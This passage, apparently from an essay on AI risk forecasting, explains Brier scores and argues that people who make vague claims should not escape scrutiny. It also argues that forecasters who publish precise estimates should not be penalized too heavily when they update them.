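where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. After a quiet year, someone who gave an attack a 20% chance scores 0.04 and someone who gave it 90% scores 0.81. Someone who gave no number has no score. If listeners treat that as no error, they give the vaguest person a perfect record.

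If someone forecasts a 20% chance of an incident within a year and none occurs, listeners should find them only slightly less credible, and shouldn't penalize them further for lowering their next forecast in response. Listeners should treat a developer's change of wording similarly if the developer publishes a verdict under both the old and new definitions.

Part of the objection still holds, because people who publish precise claims do attract criticism that others avoid, and some will respond by publishing less. Critics can reduce this problem by asking the same questions of people who have published nothing. Precision also has benefits that are easy to overlook. METR found it very useful to have predictions on record before the wet-lab trial. Parry and colleagues found that once forecasters had seen the result and each other's answers, their estimates of outbreak risk were much closer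 together.
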